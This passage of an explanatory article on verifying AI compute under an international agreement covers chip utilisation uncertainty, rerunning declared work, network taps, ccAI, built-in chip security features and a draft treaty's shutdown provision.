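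Utilisation is another source of doubt because, according to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. If inspectors assume high utilisation, an honest but inefficient operator will be unable to explain all its chip-hours, but assuming low utilisation would let a dishonest operator hide undeclared work.

Rerunning declared work raises a related problem. The secure facility could use Ascend chips, but a doctored chip might reproduce a false result. It could convert the code to run on chips the inspecting side trusts, but small differences in the answers would then be harder to interpret. It could also imitate the Ascend chip in software, but an expert told Baker's team that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, one second of a chip's work would take nearly three hours on a comparable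 chip.

### What developers have built

Kimpson's measurements are among the few public tests on real hardware. The research programme MATS supported the work, and Amodo Design supplied the chip and sensors. The tap of Cankaya and colleagues exists only as a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than one edge link. They note that other engineers have already built equipment that rewrites packet headers at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that developers have mostly agreed on a minimum version but have not yet announced its details.

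The closest thing to a working guard is ccAI, which Wang and colleagues (2025) built to protect customers' data. It processes the traffic on PCIe, the standard link between an accelerator and its host computer. It slowed language models on several existing accelerators by between 0.05% and 5.67%, which suggests that security hardware can handle that link without slowing the work too much. But ccAI protects the operator's data and doesn't report on the operator, and PCIe carries much less data than the links between accelerators.

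Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would combine narrow-purpose devices of this kind with a data centre that both sides have checked, where sensitive comparisons could run.

### The case for building it into the chip

A feature inside the accelerator would still give the best view of the computation, because it can record which code and data the chip used, while a tap or sensor has to infer this from outside. Baker and colleagues expect built-in features to eventually allow the smallest margins of error, and think external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That tolerance may shrink, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

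A built-in feature also comes with every chip, whereas precise external monitoring might need a separate device for each accelerator, which means making and installing millions of them. Chips diverted to a secret site would still carry a built-in log, but not an external tap. A chip that needs regular approval to run would stop working there. FlexHEG enclosures could offer the same protection if the factory fitted them before delivery.

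The inspecting side could use both approaches, relying on sensors and edge taps for the Ascend chips already in service and requiring a security block in the 970. Where both are present, inspectors could compare the chip's signed log with the tap's hashes, so a cheating state would have to falsify two records made by different hardware. For sites where neither gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.
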